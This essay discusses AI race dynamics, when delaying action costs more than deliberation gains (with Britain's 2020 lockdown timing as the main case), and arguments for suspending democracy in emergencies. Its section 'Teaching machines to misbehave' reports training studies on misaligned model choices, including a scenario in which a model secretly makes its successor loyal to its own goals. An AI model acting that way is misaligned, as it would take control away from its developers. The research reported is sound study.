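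In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask whether AI could revive the argument. They see reasons for doubt, because most policymakers still regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might risk a war if it saw the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. An AI race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes advanced chips for much of the world.

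Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries enforce an international ban on large AI training runs by bombing data centres that broke it, even at some risk of nuclear war. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), Torres compares this proposal to an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, that chance amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than the population of Germany. A president who acted on this calculation might destroy the country.

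Häggström meant the example as a warning against such arithmetic. The president in it also ignores response risk. A nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war, with perhaps more than a one-in-a-million chance of ending in human extinction. Yudkowsky's proposal is much less extreme, because it uses conventional weapons, gives countries notice, and would require no attack if the threat worked. But it still relies on a nuclear-armed government backing down, which is risky to assume if that government thinks its survival depends on AI.

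### Companies that worried people founded

Some of the leading AI companies grew out of fear of AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left in 2021 to found Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.

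The founders had wanted to make AI safer, but each new company added a competitor to the kind of race they had warned about. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers treated it as an emergency and released a rival chatbot within months. Anthropic had held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid speeding up competition, but released a version in March 2023.

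OpenAI probably brought public competition in AI forward, but it is uncertain whether it did so by months or by years. Google researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and the company already had a capable chatbot that it had not released. Computers were also getting cheaper, regardless of anyone's fears about AI.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the obvious objection in its title. The companies usually reply that if careful people refuse to compete, the technology will still arrive, and less careful people will control it.

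The two-developer example shows what that reply requires. Suppose a careless developer will hurry whatever anyone else does. If the worried developer stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If it joins and hurries, each developer wins half the time, and the risk when the careless one wins is 30%. To bring the overall risk below 20%, the worried developer has to keep its own risk below 10%, less than a third of its rival's. That would be hard to do while winning as often as its rival and facing the same commercial pressure.

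A company that develops AI because it worries about the risks can also do good without winning the race. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied safety measures to the dangerous abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. This supports the case for worried companies taking part, because a company outside the industry could hardly have set that example. But the policies are voluntary, and the companies can weaken them if a competitor gets ahead.

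### Talking about a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of an actual race, such as the incentive to cut corners. Talk of a race can be dangerous even when there is no race, because it gives each side a reason to expect the other to hurry.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the actual race is mostly between American companies.

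Some of the evidence comes from a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on another paper. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and argued that OpenAI should therefore get billions of dollars of public money. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Its government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious national project would require.

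There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. A secret programme, like the Manhattan Project, wouldn't appear in a published strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, also cast doubt on whether the United States and China were racing, and Rendall and colleagues thought in October 2026 that China still did not appear determined to race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to join in if the idea of a race takes hold.

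So far there is only slight evidence that American talk of an AI race is pushing China towards AGI. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new US AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. But China could also turn towards AGI simply because AI was proving useful. To determine the reason, historians would need records of what Chinese officials said to each other, which may not become public for decades.

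The story's effect on American politics is easier to show. According to Transformer, opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare reports similar arguments for a moratorium on state AI laws. People who use the story often have money at stake, though some surely believe it.

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* says that warnings about extinction also feed the race, because the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations want to build and control one. Whether they do depends on which part of the warning people believe. If they hear that AI will be immensely powerful, e goes up. If they also hear that whoever hurries will probably lose control of it, hurrying becomes less attractive. In the example with e at 0.5, a developer that puts the risk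 of being the only one to hurry above about 29% will stay careful, as long as it expects its rival to be careful too. Warnings about the technology can therefore slow a race, but many speakers also warn about the rival, which speeds it up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the United States should race, partly because a healthy lead would let it use some of its advantage to improve safety. He would be right in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's safety rises with its lead. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China wouldn't attack first and that an American government would choose to use the lead for safety. Lawfare points out that knowledge about AI is "leaky" and that competitors copy it quickly, so the lead may also be smaller than it looks.

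### Teaching machines to misbehave

Warnings about AI might affect AI systems directly, because companies train language models on text from the internet, and much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) and varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what the developers intended). In one scenario, a model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The last column covers scenarios for which the researchers had added no matching text.

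| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about misbehaving AI made up about 1% of the data. It slightly increased misaligned choices in the scenarios that matched it and had no effect in the others. After the later training that turns models into assistants, the model given the extra text made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. But when Tice and colleagues added such text only near the end of the first stage, some of the increase lasted through the later training.

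In March 2026 OpenAI researchers repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, reports that training on documents about good or bad AI behaviour changed the model's answers to similar multiple-choice questions in the expected direction. In most chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as one trained on neither. In tests where the models carried out tasks, their results did not differ significantly on average.

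Other results suggest that training documents about AI can affect how models behave, but that later training easily overrides this effect. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents describing a model's intended values changed which values it learned from identical later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to follow a trading charter even when breaking it would be more profitable. The model followed it 90% of the time, but changing just 2% of the later training examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%.

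These experiments give people little reason to stop publishing warnings for fear of corrupting AI. Most of the models were small, and choosing between two written options is a poor test of how a model would act in the world. A developer worried about the effect can also leave the warnings in its training data and add examples of AI behaving well. In the small models, this worked much better than removing most of the text about AI.

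## When waiting to deliberate costs more than it gains

Waiting can make a catastrophe more likely, as hurrying can. A parliament that debates a defence for six months leaves the country exposed to the danger meanwhile. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the members learn and how great the danger is during that time.

### A rule for delay

Suppose a government can choose a protective measure now or debate for another month. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that the feared event happens if it has not happened yet. A month's delay costs the monthly hazard rate times the loss that acting would have avoided. In return, debate makes a wrong choice less likely. The government should keep deliberating as long as:

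```
monthly fall in chance of error × cost of a wrong choice
    >  monthly hazard rate × avoidable loss
```

Suppose the avoidable loss is 1,000 and the event has a 0.5% chance of happening each month, or about 6% within a year. Each month of delay adds an expected loss of 5. Debate cuts the chance of choosing the wrong measure from 40% to 25% in the first month and to 20% in the second. If a wrong measure causes a loss of 100, the first month of debate reduces the expected loss by 15 and the second by 5. The government should debate for one month and then act, because the benefit of a second month would only equal the expected loss from waiting.

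Now suppose the government can reverse the measure, which limits the loss from a mistake to 20. The first month of debate then gains 3 but loses 5, so the government should act now and hold the debate while the measure is in force. The table shows the expected loss from a mistake plus the expected loss from the delay.

| Months of debate | Chance of error | Total if a mistake costs 100 | Total if a mistake costs 20 |
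|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 25% | 25 + 5 = 30 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 + 10 = 30 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

Debate can be worthwhile even when a huge avoidable loss is at stake, because a wrong measure may also do huge harm. If a mistake could do as much harm as the catastrophe (1,000), the first month of debate would gain 150 and the second 50, so the government should use both.

Waiting helps only if people learn something from the debate. In the example they learn less each month, much as extra time improves an individual's accuracy by less and less. If the two sides only repeat their positions, the chance of error stays at 40% and each month of delay does harm without any benefit.

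### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that acting removes the hazard completely, which few measures do. If the measure removes only half of it, the loss from a month's delay is 2.5 instead of 5. The government should then debate for two months if the loss from a mistake is 100, and for one month even if it is 20. So a weak remedy is less urgent than a strong one against the same danger. A measure that increases the hazard, for example by starting an arms race, is worth delaying even if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

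*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI, where the protective measure is a pause in development. Gan distinguishes the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of running existing models. A pause stops the first but not the second, so it is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn enough during it to outweigh the continuing exposure.

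The example also assumes that the government knows the hazard rate. The right decision changes a lot within a range that experts could easily disagree about:

| Monthly hazard | Cost of a month's delay | If a mistake costs 100 | If a mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Debate for at least two months | Debate for one month |
| 0.5% | 5 | Debate for one month | Act now |
| 2% | 20 | Act now | Act now |

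When the hazard is uncertain, a month of debate may reveal whether it is high or low, which is a further reason to wait. But if the hazard doubles every month, the loss from the second month of delay is 10 instead of 5, and a government that planned to debate for two months should stop after one.

The case for acting first and debating later depends most on the assumption that reversal stays possible. If a "temporary" measure becomes permanent, the harm from a mistake rises from 20 to 100. The first month of debate is worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds 33, which happens when the chance of permanence is more than about one in six. Congress made 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 temporary surveillance provisions permanent. One law can't establish a general rate, but a legislature with that record shouldn't assume that a new power will expire.

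### Keeping choices open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why people who expect to learn more should be wary of choices they can't undo. Suppose a dam that would permanently flood a valley is equally likely to bring a net benefit of 60 or a net loss of 40, depending on how much people turn out to value the valley. Building it now has an expected value of 10. If the government waits a year and learns which it is, it can build only in the good case, and the expected value rises to 30. The difference of 20 is the option value of waiting, which exists even if the government is indifferent to risk. Waiting is worthwhile unless the loss from a year without the dam is greater than 20.

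People often use this argument to urge caution about new laws and large projects, but doing nothing can be irreversible too. A government that closes concert halls because of a new virus can reopen them in a fortnight, but if it waits for proof that the virus is dangerous, it can't go back to having only a hundred cases. Option value then favours acting early, because that leaves more choices open than waiting does. When both courses are irreversible, as they may be when a state considers a preventive war, the argument can favour either side, and the decision depends on the estimates.

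Governments can also delay to avoid responsibility. The Ideas Letter's *Post-Technocratic Pathways for Responding to Emergencies* discusses "executive underreach", a term from the legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele for a national government's deliberate failure to address a crisis when it has the legal power and the means to do so. Scholars have applied the term to how Presidents Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump handled COVID-19. Such a government may fail in its duty to protect people's lives even if it suspends nobody's rights.

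### A week in March 2020

Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown is among the best-studied cases of late action. On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to limit their social contacts, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. In its *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, summarised the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

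Ministers lost the month for deliberation as well as for action. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, weak testing and surveillance hid how far the virus had spread, and the UK Cabinet was often sidelined. Ministers therefore learned very little during the delay, which still did its full harm. None of the four governments had a plan for entering or leaving a lockdown. The Ideas Letter suggests that citizens' assemblies could discuss, before the next pandemic, which rights a government must preserve. Under the rule, time spent on debate adds the least risk at that stage, because the hazard is still low.

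Hallett found that if the advisory measures had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. At the least, there would have been time to see whether the milder measures were working, which is the option-value argument for acting early. Hallett concluded that by 23 March the governments "had no choice", but only because of what they had already done and failed to do.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) put the cost of locking down a week late at about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. The figure comes from a model by an Imperial College London team, which Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) describe in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*,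 used a simpler model and found a larger effect. These are the two models' estimates of deaths in England:

| Timing | Knock and colleagues (to 1 July) | Arnold and colleagues (to 1 June) |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 48,600 | 46,400 |
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 12,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | – | 3,100 |
| One week later | 132,800 | – |

Knock and colleagues give a wide range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths had the lockdown begun one week earlier, so acting sooner might have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000 lives.

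In the simpler model, a week mattered so much because cases grew much faster before lockdown than they fell during it. Arnold and colleagues estimate that new cases grew by about 21% a day before any measures took effect, which multiplies them by 1.21^7, or 3.8, in a week. Removing one week of this growth leaves about 26% of the cases, which matches the 74% reduction the researchers found. Under lockdown, cases fell by about 4% a day, so the country needed about five weeks to undo one week of growth. Arnold and colleagues estimate that acting a week earlier would have cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

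In these models, earlier action would have protected both lives and liberty, so the choice was not simply between them. Timing mattered much less once cases were falling. Knock and colleagues estimate that keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, compared with 23,000 for starting one week sooner. Time spent debating how to leave a lockdown usually does less harm than time spent debating whether to enter one.

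### What the critics dispute

Britain's statistics regulator objected to the inquiry's summary, which said that modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, wrote that this overstated the certainty and could mislead the public, though he did not question the inquiry's conclusions. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that the word was "too definitive", but pointed out that the main report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. Connah added that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

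Humpherson also found that the summary described the figure as the effect of an earlier lockdown alone, but the modellers had moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown forward by a week. With the growth rates in Arnold and colleagues' model, moving only the lockdown would have halved daily cases later in the spring, while moving both would have cut them by about four-fifths. A good part of the benefit came from earlier advice, which requires no emergency powers.

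The statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, doubt that the lockdown was needed to make infections fall. Working backwards from dates of death, using the known spread of times between infection and death, they found that infections in England had peaked before the 23 March lockdown. Two large population surveys gave similar timing. Knock and colleagues had found infections rising until the lockdown, but in their model contact rates could change course only at 12 chosen dates. When Wood and Wit allowed more flexible changes and corrected some other assumptions, the estimated peak moved to before the lockdown.

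Wood and colleagues repeated the exercise for ten countries. The turning point coincided with a full lockdown in only two cases, the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. They also checked an early forecast that about 35,000 people would die in Sweden's first wave under social distancing without a lockdown; fewer than 6,000 did.

This is strong evidence that voluntary changes did more, and compulsion less, than many people believed in 2020. But it doesn't show that waiting was harmless. If milder measures and people's own caution had already turned the epidemic around, bringing them forward by a week would have saved many lives without a stay-at-home order. Hallett also thought the order might have been avoidable. The disagreement between Wood and colleagues and the inquiry is over whether compulsion was still necessary on 23 March.

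Both sets of modellers assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. That may be too optimistic, since people would have seen fewer deaths in Britain and less alarming news from Italy. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier, so some of the 23,000 deaths might only have been postponed.

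Critics also say that the models left out the harm done by the measures. Wood and colleagues estimate that the British response cost at least £1 trillion and saved at most 3 million years of life. That is about £330,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the health service usually pays for a treatment. They attribute the whole economic loss to the measures, although frightened people would have avoided shops and restaurants anyway. Still, a government can't apply the rule without estimating what a wrong measure would cost. But if acting sooner would have halved the lockdown, the high cost of lockdowns is a reason to act sooner.

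The autumn of 2020 is a clearer case of harmful delay. Infections were rising again, and ministers had better data and knew much more about the virus, so they could learn much less from another fortnight of discussion than in March. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not introduce a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. The inquiry found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national one in November. Scotland imposed strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

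### Who sets the hazard rate

Whoever supplies the hazard rate largely decides whether debate continues, even though the rule looks neutral. In the example, a minister who wants to act at once need only persuade parliament that the monthly hazard is 2% rather than 0.5%, while one who wants to avoid an expensive decision can claim that it is 0.1%.

British estimates of the danger from COVID-19 were wrong in both directions. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, so the argument for waiting had relied on a far too low estimate. In December 2021, when the Omicron variant arrived, government modellers strongly suggested that new restrictions were urgently needed. They argued that acting early would leave time to see whether the measures were enough, much as Hallett later argued about March 2020. Ministers in England declined to lock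 down again, and far fewer people needed hospital beds than the most prominent projections had indicated.

One University of Warwick scenario allowed for Omicron being only a tenth as severe as the previous variant, and the low end of its range covered what happened. Wood and colleagues say the official advice did not present this scenario as credible. They suspect that another team's projections received more prominence partly because their range was narrower, although it was narrower because the projections left out a major source of uncertainty. In the inquiry's view, the governments took a risk, because a more severe variant would have been disastrous. The good outcome doesn't settle whether the decision was sound, but parliament needed to see the whole range to judge the decision.

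Most scientific advice reached British ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes its role as providing a single source of advice that reflects a consensus across disciplines. Ministers can use a consensus quickly, but it may hide how far the experts disagree. SAGE dealt only with scientific questions. No body of similar standing estimated the harm that restrictions would do, and Hallett's inquiry found that the governments had not examined that harm seriously enough. Ministers therefore had far better advice about the harm of waiting than about the harm of choosing wrongly.

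Wood and colleagues want governments to give a "red team" as much weight as SAGE when considering such a costly measure. They also want outsiders to have the data. British officials closely guarded figures on hospital-acquired infections, so independent statisticians could not fully check the models. Tests existed in January 2020, but nobody began testing random samples of the population until 25 April. An earlier survey would have helped both those who feared delay and those who feared overreaction.

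Estimates for AI are much harder to check because there are no past cases to count. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging whether a company has exceeded the cap. The choice of assessors would then matter as much as the cap. The group's worked example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of development at full speed, which averages nearly 8% a month. At that rate, the loss from a month's delay in the example above would be 77. Even a debate that removed every chance of error would gain only 40, so anyone who accepts the group's figure should act at once, while someone who thinks the hazard is 0.1% should keep deliberating.

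People can also disagree about which deaths the hazard includes. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today will die of disease and old age, and advanced AI might save many of them, so a pause has its own hazard. Bostrom concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he would often pause briefly before full deployment. A commenter on *optimal timing for superintelligence mundane considerations*, the online version of the argument, objects that it has a planner decide when to operate without asking the patient.

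A parliament can rely less on any one estimate of the hazard rate by working out the rate at which its decision would change. In the example, if a mistake costs 100, the first month of debate is worthwhile as long as the monthly hazard is below 1.5%. If a mistake costs 20, the threshold is 0.3%. Members who think the hazard is 2% can then agree to act with those who think it is 10%, without settling who is right.

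## Whether a grave danger can justify suspending democracy

A parliament that weighs the harm delay could do still decides for itself when to stop debating. Some theorists have asked whether a danger can be so grave that parliament, voters and courts should lose the power to decide how to respond. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, argued that in an extreme emergency somebody always takes that power from them.

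### Schmitt and the exception

Schmitt wrote in 1922 that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", meaning a situation in which the normal rules stop applying. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt (1888-1985)* treats this line as a first step towards his critique of liberal faith in the rule of law. His argument begins with ordinary law, where a general rule doesn't settle how to apply it to a particular case. Somebody has to interpret the rule, and its content doesn't determine who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that he concluded an authority prior to the law must decide. An emergency makes this problem much worse, because nobody can list in advance every danger a state may face. No rule can therefore fix when the rules should give way, and whoever decides that holds the real power.

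Schmitt was right that lawmakers can't foresee every danger, but they can still decide in advance who will judge each one, just as a hospital can name the doctor on call without knowing what the next emergency will be. Lawmakers do this through emergency provisions, which *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* defines as the rules on who can declare an emergency, when, and which powers each office then has.

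A constitution can also let one group declare an emergency and give the emergency powers to someone else. In Germany, the chancellor takes command of the armed forces in a state of defence but can't declare one alone. The two chambers of parliament declare it, with a two-thirds vote in the lower house. If an attack begins before parliament can meet, the declaration takes effect automatically.

The Weimar Republic, where Schmitt made his name, lacked this separation. Its president could both declare an emergency and rule by decree. The parliament, called the Reichstag, could cancel a decree, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled a budget decree, and President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version of the decree.

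Schmitt could reply that a constitution can't restrain a president if the army obeys him. The same is true of any law, but declaring an emergency still doesn't make someone sovereign. After South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, members of parliament got past the soldiers and voted to end it, as the constitution allowed, and the president complied.

### Safety before rights

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, makes a different argument, based on what gives a government the right to rule:

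1. A government is legitimate only if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future (foundational legitimacy).
2. It must also use its power in acceptable ways (contingent legitimacy). Most people now think this requires democracy and individual rights, but the standard has varied between cultures and periods.
3. When safety and these standards conflict, safety comes first, because people have to live before they can live well.
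4. Climate change may threaten safety so gravely that democratic procedures and individual rights obstruct an adequate response.

If all this is true, authoritarian measures could be legitimate, or even required, until the danger has passed. Mittiga mentions limits on eating meat, censorship of climate denial, and institutions that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. Such measures would have to be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires. Mittiga presents the argument as a warning, not an endorsement, and says that people who don't want authoritarian power to become legitimate should prevent the emergencies that would call for it.

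The claim that legitimacy requires safety has an odd result for a country like Kiribati, whose government can't stop the sea from rising. Mittiga holds that a powerless government can't be legitimate, so Kiribati's would lose its right to rule because of other countries' emissions. Nearly every other government also falls short on climate change, so the standard hardly helps people choose between them.

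The priority of safety is more plausible, but it justifies less than it seems to. People must be alive to vote, but not every gain in safety is worth more than the vote, and many people have risked their lives for political freedom. Mittiga allows for this by restricting the argument to serious and credible threats, but doesn't say how serious they must be. The argument also relies on viewing rights mainly as something a government can allow once people are safe. But a free press and elections help a government learn that people are in danger, so suspending them may make people less safe.

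### Is climate change an emergency?

In *Resistindo à tentação autoritária*, the Portuguese version of a *Journal of Democracy* essay, Lazar and Wallace (2025) reject the idea that climate change justifies emergency powers. They distinguish a crisis, which anyone can proclaim by describing a threat and a turning point, from an emergency, which a competent authority declares under legal criteria.

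Lazar and Wallace think emergency powers fit only situations that are sudden and temporary as well as dangerous and urgent, because ordinary lawmaking is impossible or inadequate only in those situations. Climate change is dangerous and urgent, but parliaments have had decades to pass laws about it and still can. People who want emergency powers for it therefore believe that democracies won't act, not that they can't. Lazar and Wallace call this a rejection of democracy.

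Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies that Lazar and Wallace give little justification for requiring an emergency to be "sudden and temporary". Suppose scientists find an asteroid that will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only sweeping international action, starting now and lasting for decades, can prevent disaster. The danger is neither sudden nor brief, but Mittiga thinks it would be an emergency that justified special legal powers. Mittiga adds that if an emergency is whatever the proper authorities declare to be one, then the governments that have declared a climate emergency have already settled the question. Lazar and Wallace regard those declarations as symbolic, which is fair, since most of them didn't change anyone's legal powers.

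The asteroid would require immediate action, but with decades of warning, parliament would have time to pass a law funding a mission to deflect it. There would be a reason to bypass parliament only if it refused. So the example doesn't undermine the distinction between a parliament that can't act and one that won't.

That distinction does little to help the people whom a refusal would harm. Many of them have no vote, because they are children, live in other countries or haven't been born. A majority that won't pay for its own protection mainly endangers itself, but one that won't cut emissions also endangers others. This is a good reason to limit the power of majorities, as bills of rights already do. But courts and treaties can impose such limits without giving the executive emergency powers.

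### How far apart the two sides are

Lazar and Wallace write that Mittiga wants rule by experts, who could restrict sceptical speech and keep people with unorthodox climate views out of office. They also link Mittiga's remark about limiting reproduction to China's one-child policy. Mittiga denies wanting any of this, and says the remark referred to contraception, tax incentives, and education and jobs for women.

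The 2021 article supports each side in part. It presents a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts", which could strike down laws, as a possible result of new standards of legitimacy, and a test to disqualify candidates with a history of climate denial as something that might be justified if necessary. Lazar and Wallace presented these possibilities as a programme, but the possibilities do come from the article. Mittiga also says that, as far as he knows, nobody claims that authoritarian governments have succeeded on climate, although the 2021 article credited several of them with stringent climate policies.

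Both sides think emergency powers are dangerous. Lazar and Wallace compare making them routine to leaving a loaded gun on a table for anyone with a cause to pick up. In Weimar, repeated rule by decree made authoritarian government look normal before Hitler used an emergency decree to suspend civil liberties in 1933. Climate activists disagree about what a dictator should do, and even if they could install one, rivals with other plans would immediately try to take over. Mittiga accepts that such powers must be strictly necessary and points out that this requirement draws on Lazar's earlier work.

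Their principles are therefore close, but neither side says clearly who should judge necessity. Mittiga complains that Lazar and Wallace never explain who the "proper authority" is. The same complaint applies to an expert court that could overturn votes, because the court would have a large say in whether the country still needed it.

Mittiga also objects that Lazar and Wallace offer only two choices, Western democracy as it is or a regime like China's. He prefers disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies that are chosen by lot and have legal authority, and suggests that this could be "more democratic and more authoritarian" at once. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) answer that they don't endorse existing institutions and see the ability to change them as one of democracy's main strengths. They also insist that eco-authoritarianism is not a straw man. Their original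 essay provides some evidence by quoting the writer Andreas Malm, who wants a Leninist response to climate change because he thinks gradual reform has run out of time.

A citizens' assembly with legal authority doesn't suspend democracy if an elected parliament creates it and can abolish it. If protesters forced such an assembly on an unwilling parliament, both bodies would claim to represent the public, and the country would again have to settle who decides.

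### Do autocracies act faster or better?

If authoritarian governments are no better at preventing disasters, there is little reason to accept one for the sake of safety. Lazar and Wallace say that democracies do more against climate change, especially where corruption is low. They say four works cited in Mittiga's own 2021 article support this. Wallace is more cautious in Good Authority's *Can Democracy Solve the Climate Crisis*, where he says authoritarians have "if anything, a worse track record". Mittiga thinks the few existing studies show no clear advantage for either kind of regime, and that corruption or economic development seems to matter more. Annual global emissions have grown by more than 50% since 1992, and almost every government has done far less than necessary.

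These claims are partly compatible. A country can adopt more climate policies than its neighbour and still do far too little, so democracies may do better on average even though nearly all of them are failing.

*Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) agrees that authoritarianism is not the answer, but doesn't treat regime type as the main constraint, since fossil-fuel interests can capture the political process in both democracies and autocracies. Autocracies also differ in their climate efforts, which depend on the combination of fossil-fuel wealth and constraints on the executive, according to *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*. Shiran Victoria Shen's *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) describes a notable gap in research on how autocracies handle climate change, although authoritarian countries produce a growing share of emissions.

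Autocracies can also make their records look better than they are. Lazar and Wallace report that Chinese officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or placed them in clean areas. This misleads their own government as well as foreign researchers.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961 while local officials reported false harvests. But Sen and Jean Drèze also found that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. Democracy had protected Indians much better from a sudden, visible disaster than from a slow one,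 which is a bad sign for how democracies will handle climate change.

China's response to COVID-19 shows both the speed and the weakness of authoritarian government. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new disease. Less than three weeks later, once its leaders had decided to act, the government closed off the city of 11 million people with a few hours' notice. Reprimanding people like Li had made it harder for those leaders to learn of the danger in time. Among democracies, Taiwan and New Zealand had very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Britain and the United States had many.

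Comparisons between countries can't show what would happen if an established democracy suspended its normal procedures. The studies of emergency powers address that question more directly. They found no sign that stronger powers saved lives in natural disasters or that violating democratic standards reduced COVID-19 deaths. Mittiga's conditions require a reasonable chance of success. On present evidence, replacing a democracy with an authoritarian government to protect the climate doesn't meet them, though a narrower measure, such as taking over a power company, might.

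### Rawls and untried systems

Existing autocracies are not the only alternatives to democracy. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, consider systems that would keep most liberal rights but give up equal votes. They start from a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls, called the original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal basic liberties, including an equal right to vote and hold office. Porter and Gibbons argue that they would have a reason not to require equal political rights:

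1. Since they might belong to any generation, they would want earlier generations to have kept existential risk low.
2. It is doubtful that democracy always keeps it lowest. Most voters know little about politics and gain little by correcting their mistakes, and elections reward politicians for quick results.
3. Some other system that protects the remaining liberties might do better, but nobody knows which.

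Porter and Gibbons conclude that justice should permit experiments such as giving better-informed citizens more power or choosing legislators by lot. They leave open whether the risk is outweighed by other considerations, such as Rawls's view that equal political rights support people's self-respect.

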